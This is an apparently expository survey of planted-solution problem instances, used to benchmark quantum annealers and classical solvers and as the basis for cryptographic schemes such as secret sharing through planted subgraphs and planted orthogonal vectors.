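Planted instances are useful for testing solvers because the optimum is known before the test begins. Many test problems ask for the best assignment when every assignment violates some constraints, so an answer cannot be checked directly, as a graph coloring can by one pass over the edges. An answer that violates 40 constraints is correct only if no assignment violates fewer, and the answer itself does not show this. Trying every assignment is practical for roughly 30 variables, according to Hahn, Pelofske and Djidjev (2023), in *Posiform Planting*. Pelofske, Hahn and Djidjev (2024), in *Increasing the Hardness of Posiform Planting Using Random QUBOs*, gave the commercial exact solver CPLEX two days per problem, and it reached about 300 variables on one type of graph and 700 on another. The largest quantum annealer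 they tested handles 5,627.

Most of these tests use the Ising model, in which each variable is a spin s_i with the value +1 (up) or −1 (down). The solver looks for a ground state, meaning an assignment with the lowest possible energy

E(s) = Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ h_i s_i.

The couplings J_ij and fields h_i define the instance. A negative coupling favors equal spins, and a positive one favors opposite spins. A coupling is satisfied if its term in the sum is negative and violated if that term is positive. Substituting s_i = 1 − 2x_i gives an equivalent problem in 0/1 variables, known as a QUBO (quadratic unconstrained binary optimization).

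D-Wave builds quantum annealers for such problems. Each spin is a superconducting circuit, or qubit. A run starts with a strong field that puts every qubit in an equal superposition of up and down. The machine then weakens this field while strengthening the couplings, and finally reads out the spins. Only certain pairs of qubits are physically connected, so a generator has to fit its couplings to a fixed hardware graph.

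An annealing run takes microseconds and often misses the ground state. If each run succeeds with probability p, reaching a 99% chance of at least one success takes ln(0.01)/ln(1 − p) runs, or 44 runs for p = 10%. The time to solution is this number of runs multiplied by the length of a run.

### Frustrated loops

Hen, Job and colleagues (2015), in *Probing for quantum speedup in spin glass problems with planted solutions*, build instances from loops in which no assignment satisfies every coupling. In a ring of six spins, for example, the planted state might have all spins up. If all six couplings are −1, this state satisfies them all and has energy −6. If one coupling is +1 instead, the state satisfies five and violates one, so its energy is −5 + 1 = −4.

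No other state has lower energy. Each spin belongs to two couplings, so reversing it changes the status of both, and the number of violated couplings stays odd. At least one coupling is therefore always violated. Of the 64 possible states, 12 reach −4, because any of the six couplings can be the violated one and reversing all the spins together leaves the energy unchanged.

The generator adds up many such loops:

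1. Choose a random planted state.
2. Start a random walk on the hardware graph and stop when it meets its own path. Keep the closed loop and discard the tail.
3. Give each coupling on the loop the sign that the planted state satisfies, then reverse one of them.
4. Repeat for M loops and add the couplings wherever loops overlap.

Let E_j be the energy of loop j and s* the planted state. Since s* minimizes every E_j, any state s satisfies

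E(s) = Σ E_j(s) ≥ Σ E_j(s*) = E(s*).

The planted state is therefore a ground state of the whole instance, though perhaps not the only one. Any other ground state must also minimize the energy of every loop, so someone who knows the loops can treat the instance as a constraint problem in which each loop has exactly one violated coupling. Zhang, Wagenbreth and colleagues (2018), in *Advantages of Unfair Quantum Ground-State Sampling*, used this structure to list all ground states of about 2,000 instances with 504 spins each.

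Hen and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to recover the loops from the summed couplings. Detecting that loops were used is much easier, though it doesn't reveal the planted state. Every loop through a spin adds two couplings of ±1 at that spin, so the couplings at each spin sum to an even number. If the couplings were independent random integers, odd and even with equal probability, the sums at all 503 spins of a connected graph would be even with probability 2⁻⁵⁰².

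### Loop density and the D-Wave Two

The signs of the couplings can reveal the planted state. In a loop of eight spins, seven of the eight couplings correctly indicate whether their two ends agree in the planted state. If 30 such loops share a coupling, on average about 26 contribute the correct sign and four the wrong one. At high loop densities, one can therefore recover the planted state by following the signs from spin to spin. At very low densities, the loops do not touch, and each is easy to solve separately.

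Hen and colleagues tested the range between these extremes on a D-Wave Two with 503 working qubits. They generated 12,600 instances from loops of at least eight spins, with 100 instances for each combination of size and density. The median time to solution was longest at about 0.17 loops per spin, or 86 loops on the full machine. All the classical algorithms they tried were also slowest near 0.2. The planted state violates the largest share of couplings at about 0.25, so frustration and difficulty peak at similar densities.

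The researchers then compared how the solution time grew with the number of qubits. At the densities with the hardest instances, it grew faster on the D-Wave Two than for the best classical algorithms. Above about 0.4 loops per spin, it grew more slowly on the D-Wave Two, even compared with Hamze–Freitas–Selby, a specialized algorithm that exploits the chip's layout.

That apparent advantage may have come from the machine's minimum run time of 20 microseconds. This was longer than small problems needed, so it inflated their solution times and made solution time seem to grow more slowly with problem size than it did. The experiment could therefore rule out a quantum speed-up at low loop densities, but it could not confirm one at high densities.

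### A scaling advantage over simulated annealing

Confirming an advantage requires instances for which the best run time is longer than the machine's minimum. Albash and Lidar constructed such a class in *Demonstration of a scaling advantage for a quantum annealer over simulated annealing* (2017) for the D-Wave 2000Q, which has just over 2,000 qubits arranged in cells of eight. They tied the qubits in each cell together to act as one large spin, then planted frustrated loops on the square grid of cells.

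These instances alone would have been easy to solve, because a matching algorithm can find the ground state of a planar grid without fields in polynomial time. Each frustrated square has an odd number of violated couplings, so the violated couplings form paths that link frustrated squares in pairs. The ground state corresponds to the pairing whose paths have the lowest total energy.

Albash and Lidar therefore added a gadget to a tenth of the cells. It consists of extra couplings and fields on a cell's eight qubits, chosen so that the planted state is still optimal but the next-best states differ from it in about seven of the eight. Simulations of the gadget indicate that a quantum annealer has to tunnel through an energy barrier between the next-best states and the planted state. The fields also make the matching algorithm perform poorly.

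With the gadgets, the best run time could be measured, and it was about 50 microseconds for a typical instance of the largest size. As the grid grew from 12 × 12 to 16 × 16 cells, with 1,000 instances per size, the annealer's solution time increased more slowly than that of simulated annealing with single-spin updates. The difference was significant at the 95% level for both easy and hard instances.

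However, simulated quantum annealing, which imitates the quantum process on an ordinary computer, scaled much better than the quantum annealer, as did simulated annealing with moves that flip a whole cell at once. Albash and Lidar therefore claim an advantage over one classical algorithm, not a general quantum speed-up.

On a second class of planted instances, called hardware-planted, the annealer scaled worst. The table shows the fitted growth in median solution time when the grid grows from 8 × 8 to 16 × 16 cells.

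| Solver | Fitted exponent per row of cells | Growth from 8 × 8 to 16 × 16 |
|---|---|---|
| D-Wave 2000Q | 0.820 | about 710 times |
| Hamze–Freitas–Selby | 0.796 | about 580 times |
| Simulated annealing, single spins | 0.617 | about 140 times |
| Simulated quantum annealing | 0.510 | about 60 times |
| Simulated annealing, whole cells | 0.420 | about 30 times |

### Tiles, random vectors and relabeled spins

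*Chook* (Perera, Akpabio and colleagues, 2020) is a software package that collects several generators. The simplest, tile planting, colors the squares of a grid like a checkerboard and places a small frustrated problem on each dark square. Each of these tiles has one coupling of +1 and three of −1 or −2. The all-up state violates only the +1 coupling, which adds as little energy as any single violation can, so it is optimal on every tile and therefore on the whole grid. The number of couplings of size 1 on a tile determines how many states minimize its energy.

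The solution of such an instance is initially easy to guess, since all spins point up and most couplings are negative. The generator therefore relabels the spins by choosing a random set of them, exchanging up and down within the set, and reversing the sign of every coupling that has exactly one end in it. This leaves the energies unchanged, but the planted state becomes a random pattern and the couplings become equally likely to be positive or negative.

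Relabeling does not hide the frustration, because it preserves the product of the signs around each square. Every dark tile is frustrated, whereas a square with random signs is frustrated half the time. A 32 × 32 grid has 512 dark tiles, so a random instance would match this pattern with probability 2⁻⁵¹². Anyone who recognizes the tiles knows the lowest energy and can check whether a proposed solution reaches it. Even so, the three-dimensional version can be many orders of magnitude harder than random instances for general-purpose solvers, depending on the mix of tiles.

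Wishart planting couples every pair of spins. It draws M random Gaussian vectors w with N entries each, all perpendicular to the planted state t, and chooses the couplings so that

E(s) = (1/2N)·Σ (w·s)² + constant.

The sum is zero at s = t and cannot be negative. Difficulty rises and then falls as M/N increases. It falls because, when M is several times N, the planted state is close to the eigenvector of the coupling matrix with the lowest eigenvalue. For M = 4N, that eigenvalue is about 1 below all the others, and dropping the diagonal entries, as the generator does, hardly changes this gap.

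Two other schemes in the package modify existing ones. Deceptive cluster loops are frustrated loops on a grid of cells, as in Albash and Lidar's instances, with the couplings between cells multiplied by an adjustable factor. When this factor is small, each cell acts as one spin on a planar grid. When it is large, the instance behaves like another simple model, and at intermediate values neither simplification works. The last scheme subtracts the lowest energy from each of several planted problems and multiplies the results. This creates terms with more than two spins, but the product is zero whenever any factor is zero, so minimizing one factor is enough to minimize the product.

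### Linear equations as Ising problems

*Equation Planting* (Hen, 2019) starts from linear equations modulo 2, such as x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 0. In the test instances, each of n equations contains three variables and each variable appears in three equations. Each equation fixes the product of three spins, but most annealers only allow couplings between pairs, so Hen adds one auxiliary spin per equation. The couplings and fields are chosen so that the lowest energy for each equation is −4 if the three original spins satisfy it and −2 otherwise. An instance with n variables becomes an Ising problem with 2n spins and a ground-state energy of −4n.

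These instances are very hard for general-purpose solvers. Hen tested parallel tempering on 100 instances of each size. This method runs copies of the problem at different temperatures and exchanges them. The median time grew like exp(0.13·n), doubling with about every five additional variables. States with nearly the lowest energy typically differed from the solution in about 60% of the spins, so getting close to the lowest energy did not bring the search close to the solution.

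Gaussian elimination still solves the original equations, and in the basic construction they are easy to recover. Each auxiliary spin's only neighbors are the three variables of its equation. Its field and couplings have opposite signs if the right-hand side is 0 and the same sign if it is 1. Hen suggests hiding the equations by varying the gadgets, weighting the terms at random or mixing in other kinds of constraint, but leaves open whether any of these methods makes the equations provably hard to recover.

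Yet the planting itself is perfectly quiet. The instances used for timing have exactly one solution and as many equations as variables, so the equations are independent and every choice of right-hand sides gives exactly one solution (Z = 1). Planting a solution therefore gives the same distribution as choosing the right-hand sides at random, and no test can tell the two apart.

### Posiform planting

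Instances built from frustrated loops or tiles may have several ground states, which complicates comparisons because annealers do not find all ground states equally often. Hahn and colleagues guarantee a single ground state by using 2-SAT, in which each clause has two literals. Their generator repeatedly picks two connected variables and adds a clause that excludes one of their three incorrect pairs of values, until a 2-SAT solver confirms that only the planted assignment remains.

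Each clause then becomes a product that equals 1 if the clause is violated and 0 otherwise. "x₁ or not x₂", for example, becomes (1 − x₁)·x₂. A sum of such products with positive weights (a posiform) is zero only at the planted assignment. In one example with three variables, six clauses leave only (1, 0, 1), and their products add up to

1 + x₂ + x₃ − 2x₁x₃.

This is zero at (1, 0, 1) and at least 1 for the other seven assignments.

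Multiplying out the products merges the clauses but does not hide them well. There are many ways to write the resulting function as a constant plus products with nonnegative weights, and a linear program finds the one with the largest constant. For a posiform instance, this constant is the minimum value of the function. The remaining terms correspond to a 2-SAT formula whose only solution is the planted assignment, which linear-time algorithms can find.

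The fields also point towards the solution. As in ordinary planted satisfiability, literals are biased. Two thirds of them agree with the planted assignment, and in the Ising form the field on each spin is a weighted count of its literals. For their largest machine, Hahn and colleagues used at least 30,000 clauses for 5,627 variables. At that density, setting every spin according to its field would get about 85% of them right. (Hen and colleagues had left out fields in their loop instances because fields tended to make them easier.)

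Hahn and colleagues generated 100 instances for each of four D-Wave machines with 563 to 5,627 qubits, and made 800 runs per instance at each run time. All four machines found planted solutions, and the smallest had the highest success rates. On the two largest, runs of 0.5 and 1 microsecond failed on all 100 instances, but longer runs succeeded. Simulated annealing found the planted solution in nearly every attempt, so these instances test whether a large machine works correctly but not whether it is faster than a classical computer.

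### Adding random problems to a posiform

Pelofske and colleagues tried to make posiform instances harder by combining them with random ones. They divide the hardware graph into separate parts, put a random problem on each and solve it exactly with CPLEX. They then join the optimal assignments of the parts into one long assignment and plant it with a posiform P. If R_i is the random problem on part i, the final instance is

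Σ R_i + w·P, with w = 0.1 or 0.01.

The planted assignment minimizes every R_i and is the only one that minimizes P, so it is the unique optimum for any positive weight w.

The table gives the share of 100 instances that each machine solved at least once, and the mean time to solution for those it solved. Ranges cover the different part sizes.

| Machine | Random values ±1, w = 0.1 | Random values ±1, w = 0.01 | 20 random values, w = 0.01 |
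|---|---|---|---|
| 563 qubits | 100%, under 1 ms | 80–100%, 18–62 s | 100%, 7–9 ms |
| 1,248 qubits | 100%, 2–3 ms | 1–3%, 7–48 s | 99–100%, 0.4–1.2 s |
| 5,627 qubits | 98–100%, 0.8–2.1 s | none | none |

A smaller weight makes the instances much harder. Simulated annealing still solved every type reliably when it ran long enough. At w = 0.1, the quantum annealers did better with shorter runs, whereas longer runs worked better for plain posiforms.

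Larger random parts should also be harder to solve, and they were for the exact solver Gurobi. But their size made no noticeable difference to the annealers or to simulated annealing. For these solvers, the difficulty seems to depend on how the posiform and the random parts combine, not on how hard the random parts are alone.

The hardest version is also easy to separate into its random and posiform terms. With random values of ±1 and w = 0.01, a coefficient such as 1.03 or −0.98 is the sum of a random value and a small multiple of 0.01. Subtracting the nearer of +1 and −1 leaves the posiform contribution, as long as that contribution is smaller than 1. Coefficients in the earlier posiform instances reached about ±40, which would contribute only ±0.4 here. Couplings between different parts come from the posiform alone. One can therefore recover P and solve it without solving any of the random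 problems.

### Forced instances of Model RB

Model RB, a random constraint problem introduced by Xu and Li, allows the number of values per variable to grow with the number of variables. Each of n variables has d = nᵃ possible values, for a constant a > 0. There are m = r·n·ln n constraints on k variables each, and every constraint allows a random fraction 1 − p of the dᵏ combinations of values. Random instances almost always have a solution for r below

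r_c = a/ln(1/(1 − p))

and almost never above it.

To force a solution, the generator chooses an assignment and makes sure that every constraint allows the assignment's values for its variables. It draws the other allowed combinations of values at random. Zhou (2021) shows in *Hiding solutions in model RB* that the resulting instances are almost indistinguishable from random ones below r_c.

The second moment calculation explains why. Consider pairs of assignments that agree on a fraction s of the variables. Ignoring lower-order terms, their contribution to E_Q[Z²]/E_Q[Z]² is

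exp(n·ln n·[r·ln(1 + sᵏ·p/(1 − p)) − a·s]).

The bracket is zero at s = 0, and at s = 1 it is negative exactly when r < r_c. Under the model's standard condition k ≥ 1/(1 − p), it is convex in s, so it is never positive in between. Nearly identical solutions therefore do not dominate the calculation at any density below the threshold, and Model RB has no condensation transition. In coloring, nearly identical solutions do dominate the calculation shortly before condensation.

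Because the ratio E_Q[Z²]/E_Q[Z]² tends to 1 rather than to a larger constant, the total variation distance between forced and unforced instances tends to zero, so any algorithm has nearly the same chance of success on both. Zhou proves a corresponding result for two hidden solutions by calculating the average of Z³.

At practical sizes the distance need not be small. For the limit to apply, two unrelated assignments must typically disagree on at least one variable of every constraint. The expected number of constraints where they agree on every variable is m/dᵏ. With n = 59, a = 0.8, k = 2 and p = 1/4, each variable has 26 values and the threshold is at about 669 constraints, so this expected number is 669/676, or almost one.

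Benchmark designers also prefer instances close to the threshold, where the theorem no longer applies. At r_c the average number of solutions is one. If solutions occurred independently, about 37% of random instances would have none, so one would have to compare forced instances with solvable random instances. Zhou reports that earlier experiments near the threshold found similar difficulty for both kinds. Solution times grew exponentially with n, and instances with 59 variables were already challenging.

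### Whether a speed-up carries over

If planted and random instances have nearly the same distribution, a speed-up on either kind carries over to the other. This holds for quantum machines too, because otherwise one could detect planting from the machine's success rate. Forced instances of Model RB meet this condition in the limit, and so do Hen's equations with a unique solution. Sparse coloring instances below the condensation threshold come close, and Walk-COL ran equally fast on a planted and a random coloring instance. But results for Hen's equations carry over only to other systems of equations, which Gaussian elimination already solves.

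Frustrated loops, tiles and posiforms do not meet the condition, because simple checks on their couplings reveal how they were made. A speed-up on these instances could depend on the features that the checks detect. Hen and colleagues' measurements support this concern. The D-Wave Two took about 10 milliseconds on their hardest planted instances, compared with about 100 milliseconds for the median random instance of the same size in an earlier study. Yet simulated annealing, its main competitor, scaled less well on the planted instances than on the random ones. Switching from random to planted instances thus made the annealer look better by comparison.

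Albash and Lidar's two classes show that the ranking can change even between planted instances on the same machine. They designed the gadgets to create barriers that favor tunneling, and they propose searching for instances on which simulated quantum annealing beats other classical methods by the largest margin. This is a reasonable way to find out where quantum effects might help, but a large margin on instances selected for it is little evidence of how often similar instances occur elsewhere.

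Random instances on an annealer's hardware graph are also imperfect benchmarks. On the early D-Wave graphs, random couplings produce a glassy state only at zero temperature, which may make the instances too easy for classical algorithms. Planted instances can be harder, and their difficulty is adjustable.

Poor results on planted instances do not necessarily predict poor results on other instances either. Summing many loops produces couplings of very different sizes. Once rescaled to fit the machine's range, many couplings in Hen and colleagues' instances were smaller than its control errors, so the machine may have correctly solved a slightly different problem. Hen and colleagues mention later work on similar instances that kept the couplings above the error level and found much better scaling.

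For frustrated Ising problems, the relation between planted and random instances therefore has to be measured. At sizes where an exact solver can find the optimum of a random instance, one can run the same solvers on both kinds and compare how their running times grow with size. At larger sizes, only the planted instances have known optima, and a speed-up on them carries over to random instances only if the relation measured at small sizes still holds.

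## Solved instances in cryptography

In an identification scheme, a user proves who she is by showing that she knows a secret that fits a public record, such as an assignment that satisfies a published formula. A zero-knowledge proof lets her show that she knows the assignment without revealing anything about it. Someone must therefore generate the formula and the assignment together. The formula must also be hard enough that nobody else can find any satisfying assignment in reasonable time, because any of them would let an impostor pass as the user. Abadi, Allender and colleagues (1990) formally defined this requirement in *On Generating Solved Instances of Computational Problems*.

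### Invulnerable generators

A generator is a randomized polynomial-time program that outputs an instance x of a given size together with a solution w, called a witness. An adversary is any polynomial-time program that receives x but not w, and it wins if it outputs any solution of x. The generator is α-invulnerable if, for every adversary, there are infinitely many sizes at which the adversary wins with probability at most 1 − α. Abadi and colleagues acknowledge that this guarantee may be useless in practice, since the hard sizes could be too large to use or difficult to identify.

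Invulnerable generators exist if and only if one-way functions do. To match the definition of invulnerability, one-way here means easy to compute but hard to invert on a fixed fraction of outputs. Given a one-way function g, a generator can draw a random w and publish x = g(w). Conversely, the map from an invulnerable generator's coin tosses to the instance x is one-way, because anyone who could invert it could recover suitable coin tosses, run the generator on them and read off a witness.

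Discarding the instances that an adversary solves can strengthen a weak generator. Suppose every adversary fails on at least a fraction α of the instances, and some adversary solves more than (1 − α)/2 of them. Once the instances it solves are discarded, hard instances make up at least 2α/(1 + α) of the rest. If no such adversary exists, the generator already meets this bound. Each round doubles the ratio of hard to easy instances, so ten rounds raise α from 0.1 to 0.99.

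Abadi and colleagues also prove that if any problem with quickly checkable solutions has an invulnerable generator, then satisfiability has one. If factoring is hard, for example, one can multiply two secret primes and translate the problem of factoring their product into a formula. P ≠ NP alone may not be enough to guarantee an invulnerable generator. It means that every fast algorithm fails on some satisfiability instances, but not that anyone can produce hard instances together with their solutions. Abadi and colleagues construct an imaginary setting, in which all programs can consult the same extra source of answers, where P ≠ NP holds but no invulnerable generator exists. A proof that P ≠ NP implies such generators would therefore need methods that do not carry over to settings of this kind.

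The obvious ways to generate instances with a known solution fail to hide it. A majority vote over literals breaks ordinary planted 3-SAT. Requiring a true and a false literal in every clause balances the literals, but statistics on pairs of variables still recover the assignment from order n² ln n clauses, and later methods need far fewer. For subset sum, the obvious generator draws n random numbers between 1 and B, picks a random subset and publishes its total. When B is large enough, an algorithm by Lagarias and Odlyzko almost always finds the subset by treating it as an unusually short vector in a lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions).

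### Hiding the answer and hiding the planting

An invulnerable generator produces instances whose planted solutions are hard to find, but the instances may still be easy to tell apart from random ones. Products of two large primes are an example. Nobody knows an efficient way to factor them on an ordinary computer, but trial division easily distinguishes them from random numbers of the same length, because about 73% of random whole numbers are divisible by 2, 3 or 5.

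A planted instance can also be easy to solve even when the planting is undetectable. For example, a planted 5-coloring of a graph with average degree 6 cannot be reliably detected, but a simple procedure colors the graph, so it would be useless for identification. If random instances have no solutions, however, an undetectable planted instance must also be hard to solve, because finding any solution would reveal the planting.

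Identification schemes, one-way functions and the uses that Juels and Peinado proposed for planted cliques need only the solution to stay hidden. Test instances for solvers should also resemble the instances that the solvers will be used on. In *The Complexity of Generating Test Instances*, Karg, Köbler and Schuler (1999) report a result of Watanabe that generating such instances is impossible for some problems, unless two classes of exponential-time problems, which most researchers believe to be different, are equal. Secret sharing based on planted graphs needs the planting itself to stay hidden, because an attacker who detects it can learn the secret.

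### Sharing a secret through a planted subgraph

Abram, Beimel and colleagues (2023), in *Cryptography from Planted Graphs*, consider a secret bit b shared among s parties. A list of allowed pairs states which two parties can reconstruct the bit together, and any other pair must learn nothing. Their scheme works as follows:

1. The dealer draws a random graph G on n vertices, with n much larger than s, and secretly assigns each party a different vertex. The edges among these vertices form a graph H on the s parties.
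2. The dealer publishes G and an altered copy of H. For an allowed pair, the copy is correct if b = 0 and reversed if b = 1, so that an edge becomes a non-edge and vice versa. For other pairs, it contains random bits.
3. Each party receives the number of its own vertex in G as its share.
4. Two allowed parties check whether G has an edge between their vertices and compare the answer with the published copy. If the two agree, the secret is 0, and otherwise it is 1.

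For example, Ann holds vertex 17 and Bob holds vertex 52. If G joins these vertices but the copy has no edge between Ann and Bob, the secret b is 1. An outsider who doesn't know their vertex numbers sees two graphs that each look random. If all pairs are allowed, G contains the copy when b = 0 and the copy's complement, with edges and non-edges exchanged, when b = 1. A test for a hidden copy of a given graph would therefore reveal the secret.

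A share takes log₂ n bits, which is (1 + δ)·log₂ s if n = s^(1+δ) is large enough for security. The shortest known shares with perfect secrecy grow faster than any fixed power of log s. Shares this short require the public graph. Without it, an attacker could store the right response to every possible message, so the secret would have to be safe even against unlimited computing power.

The same idea lets Alice and Bob reveal to Carol only the value of a function of their private inputs x and y. They represent the function as a graph with a vertex for each possible input of either person, and an edge between x and y when the function's value is 1. The setup hides this graph in a larger random graph, which Carol receives. Alice and Bob each send her the position of their input's vertex in the larger graph, and she checks for an edge between the two. For most functions with s possible inputs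 on each side, each message takes about (1 + δ)·log₂ s bits, whereas the best known protocols with unconditional security need on the order of √s bits. Each planted graph works for only one evaluation.

### What size can stay hidden, and what still leaks

The planted graph H can stay hidden in G at a much larger size than a clique can. A clique of s vertices shifts the signed count of a pattern with v vertices by about (s/√n)ᵛ standard deviations, which is small only if s is much smaller than √n. In a random H, positive and negative products largely cancel, so the shift is only about (s/n)^(v/2) and stays small as long as s is much smaller than n.

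Abram and colleagues proved that low-degree polynomials fail to detect any planted graph H with s below n^(1/2−ε), and conjectured that a random H stays hidden up to n^(1−ε). Bogdanov, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Low-degree Security of the Planted Random Subgraph Problem*, proved the low-degree version of this conjecture for almost all H. They averaged over the choice of H, which brings in the cancellation. The result covers degrees up to nearly (log n)² and still holds if the attacker knows the positions of some parties, as long as their number grows more slowly than log n.

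Some advantage remains. If G has more edges than average, H probably does too, so an outsider can compare the two counts and gain an advantage of order s/n. A party that knows its own vertex can compare the number of edges there with the number it has in the published copy, which gives a larger advantage, of order √(s/n). Bogdanov and colleagues show that low-degree polynomials cannot do substantially better. The table shows how often these two simple attacks guess the secret correctly when there are 1,000 parties and every pair is allowed.

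| Share | Vertices in G | Size of G | Outsider is right | Single party is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 bits | 4,096 | 1 MB | 58% | 66% |
| 16 bits | 65,536 | 270 MB | 50.5% | 53.9% |
| 20 bits | 1,048,576 | 69 GB | 50.03% | 51.0% |

Cryptographers usually ask for an advantage that shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n. These attacks rule that out for the basic scheme, whatever power of s one chooses for n. For the protocol with Carol, Abram and colleagues suggest splitting the function into several random-looking functions whose values combine to the right answer, and planting each in a separate graph. Messages become longer in proportion to the number of graphs, which must grow with s but can do so very slowly. They believe this makes the advantage negligible but have no proof. The harder clique distributions of Nagda and Raghavendra address the same problem.

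Slower attacks recover the secret completely. An attacker can take the first few parties in the published copy and search G for vertices with the same pattern of edges, adding one party at a time. For n = 4,096, the number of partial matches peaks at about 3 × 10²³ for an outsider and 7 × 10¹⁹ for a party that knows its own vertex. In general, this peak grows like n raised to a power of order log n.

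Larger coalitions can recover the secret without such a search. Suppose 20 parties may not reconstruct the secret among themselves, but each may do so with Bob. If b = 0, Bob's vertex has exactly the edges to their 20 vertices that the copy lists, and if b = 1, it has exactly the edges that the copy omits. Any other vertex fits each pattern with probability 2⁻²⁰, so one pass over G almost certainly reveals the secret. The scheme guarantees secrecy only against single parties and pairs, and the analysis by Bogdanov and colleagues extends this only to coalitions much smaller than log n.

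### Planted orthogonal vectors

In *The Planted Orthogonal Vectors Problem*, Kühnemann, Polak and Rosen (2025) plant solutions in a problem that polynomial-time algorithms can always solve. An instance consists of k sets of n binary vectors. The task is to choose one vector from each set so that in every coordinate at least one of the chosen vectors has a 0. Trying all combinations takes about nᵏ steps, and according to a central conjecture, no algorithm does much better in the worst case.

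With k = 2, a natural way to plant a solution is to draw two random vectors and redraw every coordinate in which both have a 1. Suppose the vectors have 1,000 coordinates and each entry is 1 with probability p = 1/4. An ordinary vector has about 250 ones, but a planted vector has about 200. Among a million vectors, about 2,000 have 210 ones or fewer, and each planted vector is in this group about 80% of the time. Comparing only the vectors in this group takes about 4 million checks instead of 10¹².

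To avoid this, one can give each coordinate the values (1, 0) and (0, 1) with probability 1/4 each and (0, 0) with probability 1/2. Each planted vector by itself is now exactly like the others. For k = 3 and p = 1/4, the corresponding probabilities are:

| Ones among the three bits | Independent bits | Planted bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27/64 | 28/64 |
| 1 | 27/64 | 24/64 |
| 2 | 9/64 | 12/64 |
| 3 | 1/64 | 0 |

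Any two of the three planted bits are independent. For example, the first two are both 1 only when the third is 0. This is one of the three equally likely ways to have two ones, so its probability is 4/64 = 1/16, as for independent bits. To generate the planted vectors, one draws the first two at random and then sets each bit of the third to 1 with probability 2/9 if the corresponding bits of the first two are both 0, 1/3 if exactly one is 1, and 0 if both are 1.

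Any k − 1 of the k planted vectors are independent and random, much as any k − 1 literals are uniform in parity planting. So a statistic that involves fewer than k of the planted vectors gives no evidence of the planting. If the vectors are long enough, the planted solution is the only one.

This independence is not enough by itself. At p = 1/2 and k = 2, the two planted vectors differ in every coordinate, and a lookup table finds them in about n steps. At p = 1/4, the planted vectors differ in half of their coordinates and unrelated ones in 3/8. With a million vectors in each set, an attacker can pick 14 coordinates at random and sort the vectors to find all pairs that differ in all 14. About a million unrelated pairs do, and the planted pair does with probability 2⁻¹⁴, so about 16,000 repetitions will probably find it. This takes about 5 × 10¹⁰ steps, compared with 10¹² for checking every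 pair. For sets of n vectors, the attack takes about n^1.71 steps at p = 1/4. The exponent stays below 2 for any fixed p, so p has to shrink as n grows, and the vectors must become longer to keep the solution unique.

Kühnemann and colleagues conjecture that, for a suitable p, finding the planted solution takes n^(k−o(1)) steps on average. The maker only writes down the vectors, which takes little more than n steps. With k = 3 and a million vectors per set, the maker would write a few million vectors, and an attacker would have about 10¹⁸ combinations to try. Doubling n doubles the maker's work and multiplies the attacker's by eight. The attacker's work is still polynomial in n, so this approach cannot meet the usual standard of security against all polynomial-time attacks. Cryptography that relies on such a gap between the maker's work and the attacker's is called fine-grained. *Hardness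 Self-Amplification in Linear Algebra and Fine-Grained Cryptography* (2026) lists one-way functions, proofs of work and public-key encryption among the field's earlier results.

For this problem, hiding the solution is nearly equivalent to hiding the fact that one was planted. Someone with a fast and reliable test for planting can replace half of the vectors in one set with new random ones and run the test again. If the planted vector was in that half, the remaining k − 1 planted vectors are independent and random, so the result is exactly a random instance. Otherwise, the planted solution is still there. Repeated halving locates the planted vectors with about k·log₂ n tests, or 60 in the example with three sets.

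### What the assumptions rest on

The planted subgraph assumption is recent, and most of its support comes from low-degree bounds. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that this evidence is limited because the low-degree conjecture requires a planted structure that survives noise, and changing 1% of the edges in G destroys the exact copy of H. Nobody knows how to apply Gaussian elimination or similar methods here, but counterexamples by Buhai and colleagues and by Mao further weaken the general argument from low-degree bounds.

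A more cautious designer can keep s below √n, where even a clique should stay hidden. Abram and colleagues prove that cliques are the easiest planted graphs for low-degree polynomials to detect. Keeping s below √n makes the shares about twice as long, and the designer still has to assume that knowing two positions does not help the attacker.

Some goals require some assumption about planted cliques. If any two of s parties can reconstruct a secret bit, unconditional secrecy requires shares of at least about log₂ s bits. Any scheme with public information and shorter shares defines a graph. The graph has a vertex for every combination of a party and a possible share, and two vertices are joined if those shares would reconstruct a 1. The real shares form a clique if the secret is 1 and an independent set if it is 0. To keep the secret hidden from each party, it must be hard to tell which of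 the two that party's vertex belongs to.

Public-key encryption can also use planted cliques. In *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography*, Ghosal, Hair and colleagues (2025) base a scheme on the standard planted clique problem and an assumption about noisy linear equations modulo 2. The scheme's security requires planted clique to resist attacks that take somewhat more than polynomial time. A scheme related to planted clique can still be insecure, and Ghosal and colleagues cite a 2024 attack by Chen and Jones that recovers the secret key of one such scheme.

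Exhaustive search can also find planted cliques in only n^(O(log n)) steps. *The planted tensor problem over finite fields* (2026) calls this inconvenient for practical protocols, which usually rely on problems whose best attacks take exponential or nearly exponential time. It proposes planting structures in tensors (arrays with three or more indices) as a possibly harder alternative.

The conjecture about planted orthogonal vectors is easier to refute, because any substantial speedup would be enough. An algorithm that took n^2.9 steps on planted instances with k = 3 would refute it, but might not refute the worst-case conjecture.
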